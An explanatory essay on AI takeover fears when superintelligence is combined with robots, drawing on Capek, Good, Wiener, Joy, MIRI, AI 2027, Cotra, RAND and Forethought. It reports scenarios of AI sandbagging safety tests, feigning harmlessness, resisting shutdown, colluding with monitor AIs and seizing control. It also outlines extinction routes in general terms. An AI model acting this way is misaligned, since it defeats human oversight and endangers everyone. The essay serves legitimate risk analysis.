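# Superintelligent AI combined with advanced robots, and the bleak futures that religious and secular writers describe

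## What do people fear when superintelligent AI is joined to robots?

Some writers fear what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any person also controlled robots able to do all physical work. People might be unable to stop or correct the machines, and perhaps would have nothing to bargain with, since nobody would need their labour. Computer scientists, economists, novelists and clergy have all written about this prospect, but they often mean different things by it.

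Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. General AI, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Definitions of AGI vary, so people who disagree about when it will arrive may mean different things by it. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle, so the term covers driverless taxis but not chatbots.

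When a kitchen pipe bursts, software alone can identify the failed joint from a photograph, order the part, find a plumber and pay the bill, but it cannot close the valve under the sink. Someone with hands has to do that, and as long as that someone is a person, they can refuse.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. People can also lose control by handing over one job after another, even if no machine hates anyone or seizes anything.

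### Four outcomes, and why they come apart

Warnings about superintelligence and robots usually describe one or more of four outcomes. In an AI takeover, AI systems decide what happens and people cannot take back control. Under rule by a few owners, the only people in charge are the handful who command the machines and no longer need soldiers or clerks to cooperate. In economic exclusion, most people own nothing that provides an income and cannot earn a living because machines do everything more cheaply. Dehumanisation, the hardest to define, is the loss of what believers and humanists consider distinctively human, such as responsibility for one's own decisions or work that other people need.

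An AI takeover could happen without causing poverty or putting a ruling clique in power. For example, machines might harvest a country's crops, unload its ships and police its streets, all coordinated by software that one day stops accepting changes. If the transport minister ordered a port to close, it would stay open. If engineers went to shut down the control centre, police machines would turn them away. Yet food would still arrive, every household would still get the same income as before, and the companies that built the system would be as helpless as everybody else.

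Even machines that obey perfectly could help someone hold on to power. If the president's brother had the access codes, for example, he could pay everyone a comfortable allowance and cancel the election. The software would have no fault, and its alignment with his wishes would keep him in office.

Exclusion is harder to bring about in a working democracy than under a dictator, because a majority with no income would presumably vote itself a share of the food. But it could still happen if the people without income were a minority. Suppose that 55 per cent of voters hold shares in the machine companies and 45 per cent do not. Even with clean elections and police machines that obey the courts, the shareholders could keep outvoting the people whose labour nobody buys any more.

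The fear of dehumanisation would remain even if the wealth machines produced were shared equally, elections stayed honest and people could still switch the machines off. People might find that nobody depends on them, that machines teach their children and sit with their dying parents, and that they have stopped making decisions because the machines make better ones. Some would welcome such a life, and whether it is a harm is a question of values that forecasts can't settle.

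The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better alignment would keep the control centre open to the engineers, but it would do nothing for the 45 per cent, and it would help the president's brother. In real life, the outcomes may also make one another more likely. People whose work nobody needs can't apply pressure by striking, which makes them easier to rule.

### The idea from 1920 to 2000

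The word "robot" comes from Karel Capek's Czech play of 1920, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in English in 1923. In the play, an island factory makes artificial workers from synthetic flesh rather than metal. It mixes the flesh in kneading troughs, a thousand robots to a batch, and has vats for the brains and a spinning mill for the nerves. The engineer who designed the robots left out everything that does not contribute to work, on the principle that the best worker is the cheapest. In the first act a robot costs 150 dollars, fully dressed, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food, and replaces two and a half workmen. The firm's business manager says that any manufacturer who does not buy robots will go under. Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years goods will have practically no price and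 people will live only to perfect themselves, but Alquist, the builder, replies that there was some virtue in toil.

By the second act, ten years later, people have given up control through a series of decisions. When workers in America smashed the robots, people gave the robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments then bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders, and that robot infantry has fired on a crowd in Madrid. Human births have stopped. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want bigger armies and the manufacturers keep ordering. The robots revolt only after all this. Their ringleaders come from a few hundred that the factory's head of physiology had secretly made more like human beings.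 They seize the weapons, radio stations, railways and ships, and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker.

Capek's play showed all four outcomes a century ago. Takeover came last, after unemployment and after governments had turned the machines on their own citizens. He attributes the revolt to resentment, and one robot announces that he wants to be master over people. The later writers discussed below do not rely on that motive. Capek's account of what leads up to the revolt has aged better, because it rests on competition between buyers who cannot risk going without robots. The robots also face a practical problem that bears on every later scenario. They cannot make more robots without the founder's manuscript, which Domin's wife Helena has burned, and even the best of them wear out in about twenty years, so they win the war but still face extinction.

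The British mathematician I. J. Good explained how machines might surpass people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, that people would then no longer need to work, and that the result would be either utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", and how to do this is now called the alignment problem.

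The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could, and its successors could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", now the usual name for rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI.

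The first part of this is almost a matter of definition, but the explosion is not. If each generation added half as much improvement as the one before it, the gains would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum would never exceed 2. The machines would keep improving towards a ceiling, with no runaway growth. Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that returns do not shrink too quickly, and whether that is true is an empirical question.

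The argument also concerns only design. An ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense has no body, so people must still build what it designs, from mining the ore to finishing the chips. Robots matter to the argument because they could remove this last human step.

People fear losing control of such a machine because they would be less clever than the thing they were trying to supervise. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* But a machine that gives honest advice on its own restraint is already under control in the sense that matters, so the proviso assumes most of what one would want to establish. Good did not conclude that people should hold back, and he opened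 his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), approached the subject through religion. The title of his short 1964 book, *God and Golem, Inc*, refers to the clay figure that a rabbi of Prague was said to have brought to life. The book grew out of lectures from 1962 and appeared just after his death, as Crichton noted in his Harvard Crimson review. It discusses modest machines: a program that learned to play checkers better, and electrical devices that could in principle copy their own pattern of behaviour into other devices. Wiener asked whether a creator can play a real game against something he has made, and lose. He found this question in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, where God contends with the Devil, whom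 he created.

His answer was that he can, and the mechanism he described is literal obedience rather than rebellion. Magic in folk tales grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out instructions in the same way. A machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory as the rules define it, even by exterminating its own side, unless someone wrote survival into the definition. People normally notice partway through that a plan is going wrong and turn back, but they can't do this if the machine cannot be inspected until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over, and he doubted that fail-safe devices would help much, because engineers can only build them against dangers they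 have already recognised.

The religious half of the book deals with the people who give the orders. Wiener revived two old names for sin, sorcery and simony (the sale of holy offices and powers), for the use of automation for private profit or nuclear war. He described a "gadget worshiper" who is impatient with human subordinates because they are unreliable and sometimes object, and who is delighted to find a servant that never talks back. Here Wiener cited *R.U.R.* He also suspected a less visible motive, the wish to shift responsibility for a terrible decision onto a device, much as a firing squad issues some blank cartridges so that no one knows who fired the fatal shot. Wiener said that none of this depends on belief in God. He used religion for its vocabulary about great power put to base ends, which the technical language of goals and feedback lacks. The book thus describes two separate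 fears, that machines will follow instructions too literally and that nobody will be left to question their masters' instructions.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in *Wired*, described all four outcomes. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so his alarm was hard to dismiss as ignorance. He had been unsettled by a talk with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and by a passage in Kurzweil's next book, which turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that the passage deserved an answer. It describes two possible futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". In the other, humans keep control, but only through a tiny elite to whom everyone else is superfluous.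 That elite might kill the rest if it were ruthless, or, if it were kind, would keep them fed, busy with hobbies and about as free as domestic animals.

Joy took the economic version of this fear from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec conceded that governments could delay this for a long time by taxing the robots' output. Joy himself worried that people would lose their humanity if they moved their minds into machines, as Kurzweil hoped they would. He doubted that the result would be human in any sense we understand.

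Joy himself added the fear of self-replication. He wrote that a bomb goes off only once, whereas one robot can become many, and he feared the same of engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). In his account, people lose control because each step is small, sensible and profitable, so no single step looks like the place to stop. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research and cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, but he admitted that technologies with such large commercial uses would be much harder to police.

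Joy reported two replies. The philosopher John Searle said that robots could not be conscious. That may be true, but all four outcomes would still be possible, because a machine can underbid a worker or guard a door without being conscious. The computer designer Danny Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is a more serious answer, but getting used to things is also how people drift into dependence in Kaczynski's account. The essay is weakest on how robots would come to copy themselves. Joy projected that computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and then called it "only a small step" from there to a robot that copies itself. He gave no argument that the step is small, and such a robot would need at least control of mines, chip plants and power stations.

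### Why the subject returned in 2025 and 2026

For most of the time since Capek, robots and intelligent software, the two things people feared in combination, belonged to different industries. Factory robots repeated fixed movements behind safety fences, and the most advanced software didn't control machinery. In 2025 and 2026 the two fields drew closer. AI progress sped up, and AI developers began to discuss Good's chain of machines designing better machines as a practical prospect. Investors also put large sums into humanoid robots, which have roughly human proportions and can in theory use the stairs, tools and doorways people already have. These robots still do far less than Capek's manager promised his customers, but their makers want to run them on the same kind of AI that already writes and plans. In 2026, four years before Joy's date of 2030, a papal encyclical also took up AI, bringing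 Wiener's mixture of technical and religious worry to a much larger readership than he ever had.

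## Does a superintelligent AI need robots to take control?

A superintelligent AI might be able to take control without robots, because people could do its physical work, knowingly or not. To carry on without those people, it would need machines that could do that work. Writers on AI takeover disagree about how long the AI would depend on people and whether people could use that dependence to regain control.

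### The argument for takeover

Experts who fear an AI catastrophe generally have one of two things in mind, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): people using very powerful AI as a weapon, or people losing control of it. Takeover is a form of losing control, and the argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals, in the sense that it keeps choosing actions that bring about some result.
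2. The result it pursues differs from what people want.
3. Money, electricity and computing power help with almost any goal, and a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing. The AI therefore has reason to gather resources and prevent a shutdown.
4. The AI is capable enough to do both while people try to stop it.
5. So the AI ends up deciding what happens.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks the whole argument is probably correct. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

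El Louadi (2025) doubts the first premise. He calls superintelligence a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble, in which investors have put trillions into hardware that quickly loses value. But a bubble can form around a technology that works, as one did around British railways in the 1840s. The other premises only describe what would follow if the first came true.

Whether an AI's goals would differ from ours depends on how developers train it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains a system called Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. OpenBrain also rewards honesty, but outside a few areas where answers are easy to check, it can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Training therefore strengthens whatever earns high scores, and Agent-4 ends up treating its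 rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. Kokotajlo and colleagues say researchers don't agree on what goals such training would produce, so this outcome is an informed guess.

The third premise gives the AI a motive but doesn't establish that it would act on it. Suppose an AI could achieve 60 per cent of its goal by serving people obediently, all of it by taking over, and none of it if it tried and failed. Trying to take over would make sense only if its chance of success were above 60 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent today but would rise to 95 per cent once robots run the factories, the AI does better to behave well until then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expects this sort of patience. According to the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung (2026), he thinks a superhuman AI would understand that people would switch it off if they saw a threat, so it might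 deliberately do badly on safety tests and pose as a harmless helper.

An AI that waits also risks being replaced. If its developers plan to replace it next year with a system that has other goals, obedience might achieve only 20 per cent of the AI's goals, so even a takeover attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success would be worth making. The AI might therefore act early and clumsily, long before any robots could help it.

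The argument first involves physical action in its fourth premise. To support its view of what a superintelligence could do, MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human in three days. But Go has exact rules, so a program can play any number of practice games inside a computer. Nobody has such rules for simulating a chip factory or a parliament. Money and orders also have no effect unless someone or something responds to them, so the AI needs people or machines to do physical work. It might gain control while people still run the power stations, yet be unable to keep going if those people were gone.

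### Acting without a body

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence could take control even if no one gave it robots. It could act through computer networks, through people it paid or deceived, and eventually through biological or molecular machines of its own design.

It is easiest to imagine an AI without robots taking control through computer networks. In 2026, AI agents with no bodies (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. Breaking into a computer is still a long way from controlling a country, because the owners can disconnect the machine and restore it from a backup.

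Human helpers could do any manual work the AI needed. A technician who receives a work order and a payment usually has no reason to ask who, or what, wrote the order. *AI 2027* makes fairly modest assumptions about the AI's powers of persuasion. Its AI lobbies officials in the ordinary way, with useful advice and traded favours. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and they think the story would still make sense if the AI were no better at lobbying than a typical corporate lobbyist. When the AI needs factories, it directs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, describes a similar intermediate stage in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over the phone.

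*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee is sceptical about robots, but he agrees that an AI could in principle make all the high-level decisions for a society while people wearing cameras and earpieces did exactly what it told them. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts that people would put up with it. That seems right for a whole society, where people would almost certainly notice the arrangement, but a few hundred contractors might go along with it if they thought they were working for an ordinary company.

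Yudkowsky's biological route is the most ambitious. According to the Rhein-Zeitung, he thinks a far superior intelligence could design tiny artificial life forms that multiply from simple raw materials and give it its own computing infrastructure. Nobody could then stop it by cutting the power to a data centre. Bacteria are the best evidence that something like this is possible, since they copy themselves within hours and need no factory. But they aren't evidence that organisms could run a superintelligence, and the first artificial organism would have to come from a laboratory that people own and supply.

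The AI would also have to get the design right without years of failed experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Creating a new kind of organism would presumably take both kinds of research. Cotra finds it hard to rule out this route and thinks it could even come before ordinary robots are good enough. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take a different kind of technology and decades of development.

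### Could the machines keep themselves running?

If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, nobody would be left to fix its data centres, and they would run only until something broke or the power stations ran out of fuel. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, its power supply and the robots that build and maintain them.

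The test is hard to pass. At first the AIs might run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers and new power sources, while repairing what they already had. Over time they would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

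Passing this test depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations on the day everyone died, even an AI capable of doing the job might not get robots to the site in time. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI being able to do such work and companies using it, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate their own work once they could. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

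She writes that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". But she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work.

Dependence also comes in degrees. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures it by how much an industry's output would fall if all the people stopped working. Today every major industry's output would fall by 100 per cent, because machines such as tractors still need people to run them. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could produce something, however little, and "parity" for the point at which losing the AIs would slow an industry more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. By the time AI reaches supremacy in making chips, power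 and everything else it runs on, she expects every country to rely on fully automated armed forces, and takeover would be trivial for AIs that wanted it. Whether AIs could take over is harder to judge at earlier stages, when people are still useful but the machines are catching up.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years, and sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree partly about robots and partly about knowledge. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra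 replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error.

They also disagree about how many people a mostly automated AI economy would still need. Cotra suggests it might be only thousands, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1 per cent of each job is spread across the world. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. The number matters for takeover as well as for extinction. An AI could pay, deceive or guard a few thousand workers in one small town. Tens of millions of workers across several continents would be much harder to supervise, and a strike by even some of them could do serious damage.

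### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

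Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Vermeer's team found disease harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get from 800,000 to 3,000, an AI would have to kill more than 99 per cent of the survivors, many of whom would have shut themselves away. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still need a way to reach those isolated groups.

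Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

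- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without human maintainers

If any one of these were missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer says extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident, but that it is not absurd to think AI could do it. He favours safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better disease monitoring, and opposes shutting down AI development.

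The report's findings, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), are less reassuring than its starting hypothesis. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out disease. They called the heat-trapping gases a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they could not say what part AI would play. They wrote that an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act physically. They also expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

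This is good evidence that killing everyone would be hard for an AI without robots. It is much weaker evidence that takeover would be hard, because an AI could rule people without killing them. The requirement that the AI aim at extinction is also easier to meet than it sounds, since an AI with no interest in human deaths for their own sake might still choose to cause them if people stood in the way of another goal. Because the team studied known threats, its findings don't settle whether Yudkowsky's self-copying organisms could work.

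### *AI 2027*: a takeover that waits for robots

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combines the two views. Its AI gains control through people, then waits until robots can replace them. The story has two endings, and the table follows the "race" ending.

| Date in the story | What happens | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against them | People |
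| November 2027 | Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and OpenBrain starts using it | People |
| December 2027 | AI is superintelligent, and people have probably their last plausible chance to control their future | People |
| Mid-2028 | Officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations | Mostly people, with the AI directing construction |
| End of 2028 | New industrial zones make a million robots a month | People and robots |
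| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, and people realise they are obsolete | Mostly robots |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors | Robots |

In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it makes itself useful instead. The robots come from an arms race. Agent-5 warns the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The pace of this growth rests on disputed assumptions about how quickly factories can multiply. In 2029 the two countries' misaligned AIs strike a bargain with each other under the appearance of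 a peace treaty.

By 2030 the AI meets all four of RAND's conditions. People have become an obstacle to its expansion, it controls the factories, it has captured governments and the media, and it no longer needs human maintainers. Drones hunt down people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, the kind of isolated survivors that concerned Vermeer's team. In their short summary of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues also have the AI release its weapon only after people have built enough robots.

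Humans lose control about a year before the factories reach a million robots a month, and two and a half years before the killing, so robots come too late to explain the loss of control. The story instead relies on nearly every human safeguard failing in turn. The committee ignores its safety team, the president turns down a Chinese offer to pause, and the older AIs assigned to monitor Agent-5 are either obsolete or colluding with it. Each failure is believable on its own, but a whole run of them is less believable, although competition with China gives people a reason to make the same mistake each time. In the other ending, which branches off at the committee's vote, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

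The scenario's dates are uncertain. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that they did not know when anyone would build AGI, that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median, which is the date by which AGI has an even chance of existing. In the story, AI takes all of 2027 to go from roughly matching a research engineer to surpassing everyone at everything, but the scenario allows for this to happen up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, it would last until the end of 2031.

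Slower AI progress would give people more time to notice and correct misalignment. But if robots kept improving in the meantime, the economy could already be largely automated when the first superintelligence arrived, which might shorten the period in which the AI depended on people.

### Losing control and losing it for good

In *AI 2027*, people lose control in practice before robots make that loss irreversible. At the end of 2027, the off switches still work, but hardly anyone in authority wants to use them, because the economy is booming and Agent-5 gives excellent advice. A scandal, a serious malfunction or a new government might change their minds, and engineers could then cut the power. By late 2029, people know that the AI's machines would overpower them if they resisted, so changing their minds would make no difference.

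An AI might also keep control for a long time while it still needed human workers. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI in control would be in no hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons on a false pretext. This is a fair reply to anyone who pictures extinction as a single sudden attack, but it assumes that the AI would keep control once it had it. That assumption is in dispute as long as the AI depends on people to run the power stations.

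Dictators depend on human workers and soldiers too, and some have ruled for decades. An engineer who refuses orders alone loses her job or worse, and for a refusal to have a chance, thousands of people must act together. An AI that read their messages could stop them from organising. Refusing could also harm everyone, because hospitals and food deliveries would by then depend on the AI. Kaczynski described a similar future, in which switching the machines off would amount to suicide. But dictators usually have loyal followers who see the regime as their own. An AI might have to rely on people it had bribed or fooled, and some of them could change sides once they learned what they were working for.

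Steps towards self-sufficiency might therefore be a useful warning sign, and Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that take them. She foresees a period in which AIs do most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while people still fill some gaps and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. She doesn't expect a clear moment when AI becomes self-sufficient.

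## How fast could robots multiply once AI runs the factories?

How long an AI would go on needing people depends largely on how fast machines could build more machines. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production that happens when robots and factories make more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of Forethought, think the number of robots might double about once a year at first, and eventually every few weeks or days. They call their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note shared to get feedback. They say the speed matters partly because many routes to AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster growth would bring the danger sooner.

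Robots are not yet multiplying at anything like this speed. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, the number of industrial robots at work rose by 9 per cent in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Davidson and Hadshar, using the federation's older figures, say the last doubling took six years. At 9 per cent a year, the next would take eight. The federation expects factories to install 806,000 robots in 2029, up from just over 600,000 in 2025, which is healthy but ordinary growth for an established industry.

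### Why robots would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion, the process Good described in which machines design better machines. They expect this order because improving AI takes a fairly narrow set of skills, people have left plenty of written records of how they do office work, and software work avoids physical breakdowns such as jammed conveyor belts. Physical jobs vary far more, and recording how people do them is expensive.

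They also expect it to run more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They think robot technology takes one to four years to double. They base that range on Goldman Sachs's estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 per cent in a year, after the bank had forecast falls of only 15 to 20 per cent. Robots also take longer to copy, because a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI once it has trained it, but has to build every humanoid robot separately.

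### From coached workers to molecular machines

In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, people still do the physical work but AI directs it, much like Lee's workers with cameras and earpieces. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, "within a few years" according to their forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*.

They get the tenfold figure by multiplying three gains:

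- **Better workers, about 2 times.** In studies of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean (roughly the best in 700) produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. AI coaching might bring everyone close to that.
- **Better firms, about 3 times.** Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.
- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could move into physical work.

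Multiplying the three gains gives 12, which they round down to 10. That still seems too high. The best firms presumably owe some of their lead to good workers and new equipment, so multiplying the first two gains counts part of the same advantage twice. The third gain assumes that moving office workers into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. That might be true in a rich country, but not worldwide, where manual workers far outnumber office workers. Without the third gain, the total is 6. The first gain could be too small, though, because it assumes that workers' output follows a bell curve. If a few people are many times better than everyone else, coaching the rest would raise output more.

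Whatever its size, this gain comes only once, because human efficiency has a limit and people can't be manufactured. The second stage, fully autonomous robot factories, removes that limit. AI-directed machines gradually take over all physical jobs, including making more machines. The factories and robots would reproduce as a group, not individually, with some factories making parts for the machines that make parts for other machines. Capek's robots could not reproduce without the founder's manuscript. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other shapes to prove more efficient later.

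The third stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things at the atomic scale. Small objects, such as bacteria, are quicker to build because they have more surface for their mass and can take in material faster, so designers would have a reason to keep making the machines smaller.

Bacteria are too simple to represent a workforce, so Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies, which have brains and respond to what they sense. At 29°C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female lays up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about once a day. Populations of rats, which are stronger and smarter, take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar therefore consider days or weeks a reasonable limit on how fast robots could ever double.

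The flies show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But a fly makes only more flies, from fruit that other organisms grew, whereas an industrial economy must also produce its own inputs. Some critics think the limit is too cautious, because evolution did not select for the fastest possible factory and a superintelligence might design a faster one. Others suggest that engineered organisms could do the building, so that the robot stage would hardly matter. Davidson has since discussed the case for weekly doublings with his colleague Will MacAskill on the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* These arguments don't help much with predicting dates, because the speed at which flies reproduce doesn't show when anyone will know how to build their industrial equivalent.

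### The case for doubling in a year

The starting speed matters more for the next few decades. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI thinking.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they already had. (The paper prints "billions" instead of "trillions", and its summary table inverts the fraction, but the answer is right.) Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the estimate because building a complex factory often takes more than a year and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, and shorten it because automated factories could run all night. They also guess that superhuman managers could make everything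 2 to 4 times as productive, which brings the doubling time down to a year or less.

The last adjustment changes the estimate the most and has the least evidence behind it. Without it, the estimate stays at around two years. Manufacturing output also includes goods that aren't useful machinery, such as breakfast cereal.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive as the average worker would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But its price includes only a share of the rent on existing factories, and rapid growth would require new ones. Doubling in five months would mean building those factories in weeks. Allowing for this, Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten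 it to about a year because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into making robots. They rightly put less weight on this method. The $240,000 figure depends on wages set while labour is scarce, and large numbers of robots would end that scarcity.

Their estimate of the initial doubling time also changes, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "on the order of a few years" in the appendix, after they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. The difference matters because everything that follows scales with the doubling time.

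### When each doubling speeds up the next

If robots never became easier to make, their number would keep doubling at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling to speed up because products tend to get cheaper by a steady percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called the experience curve. If robots became twice as easy to make, the same effort would produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double.

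Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve for how robot costs fall as production grows, so they borrowed from other industries. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware, 2 to 10 in energy and 1 to 10 in chemicals. The figure is about 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips, a well-known outlier. The only figure for robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest, is one doubling, but it comes with no raw data to check. They settle on 1 to 5 doublings for robots.

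The following simplified example covers only the number of robots, leaving out factors such as wear and raw materials. It starts with 4 million robots, slightly fewer than the 4,281,585 counted in the International Federation of Robotics' *Record 4 Million Robots on Factory Floors Worldwide* (2024). The number doubles in the first year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings.

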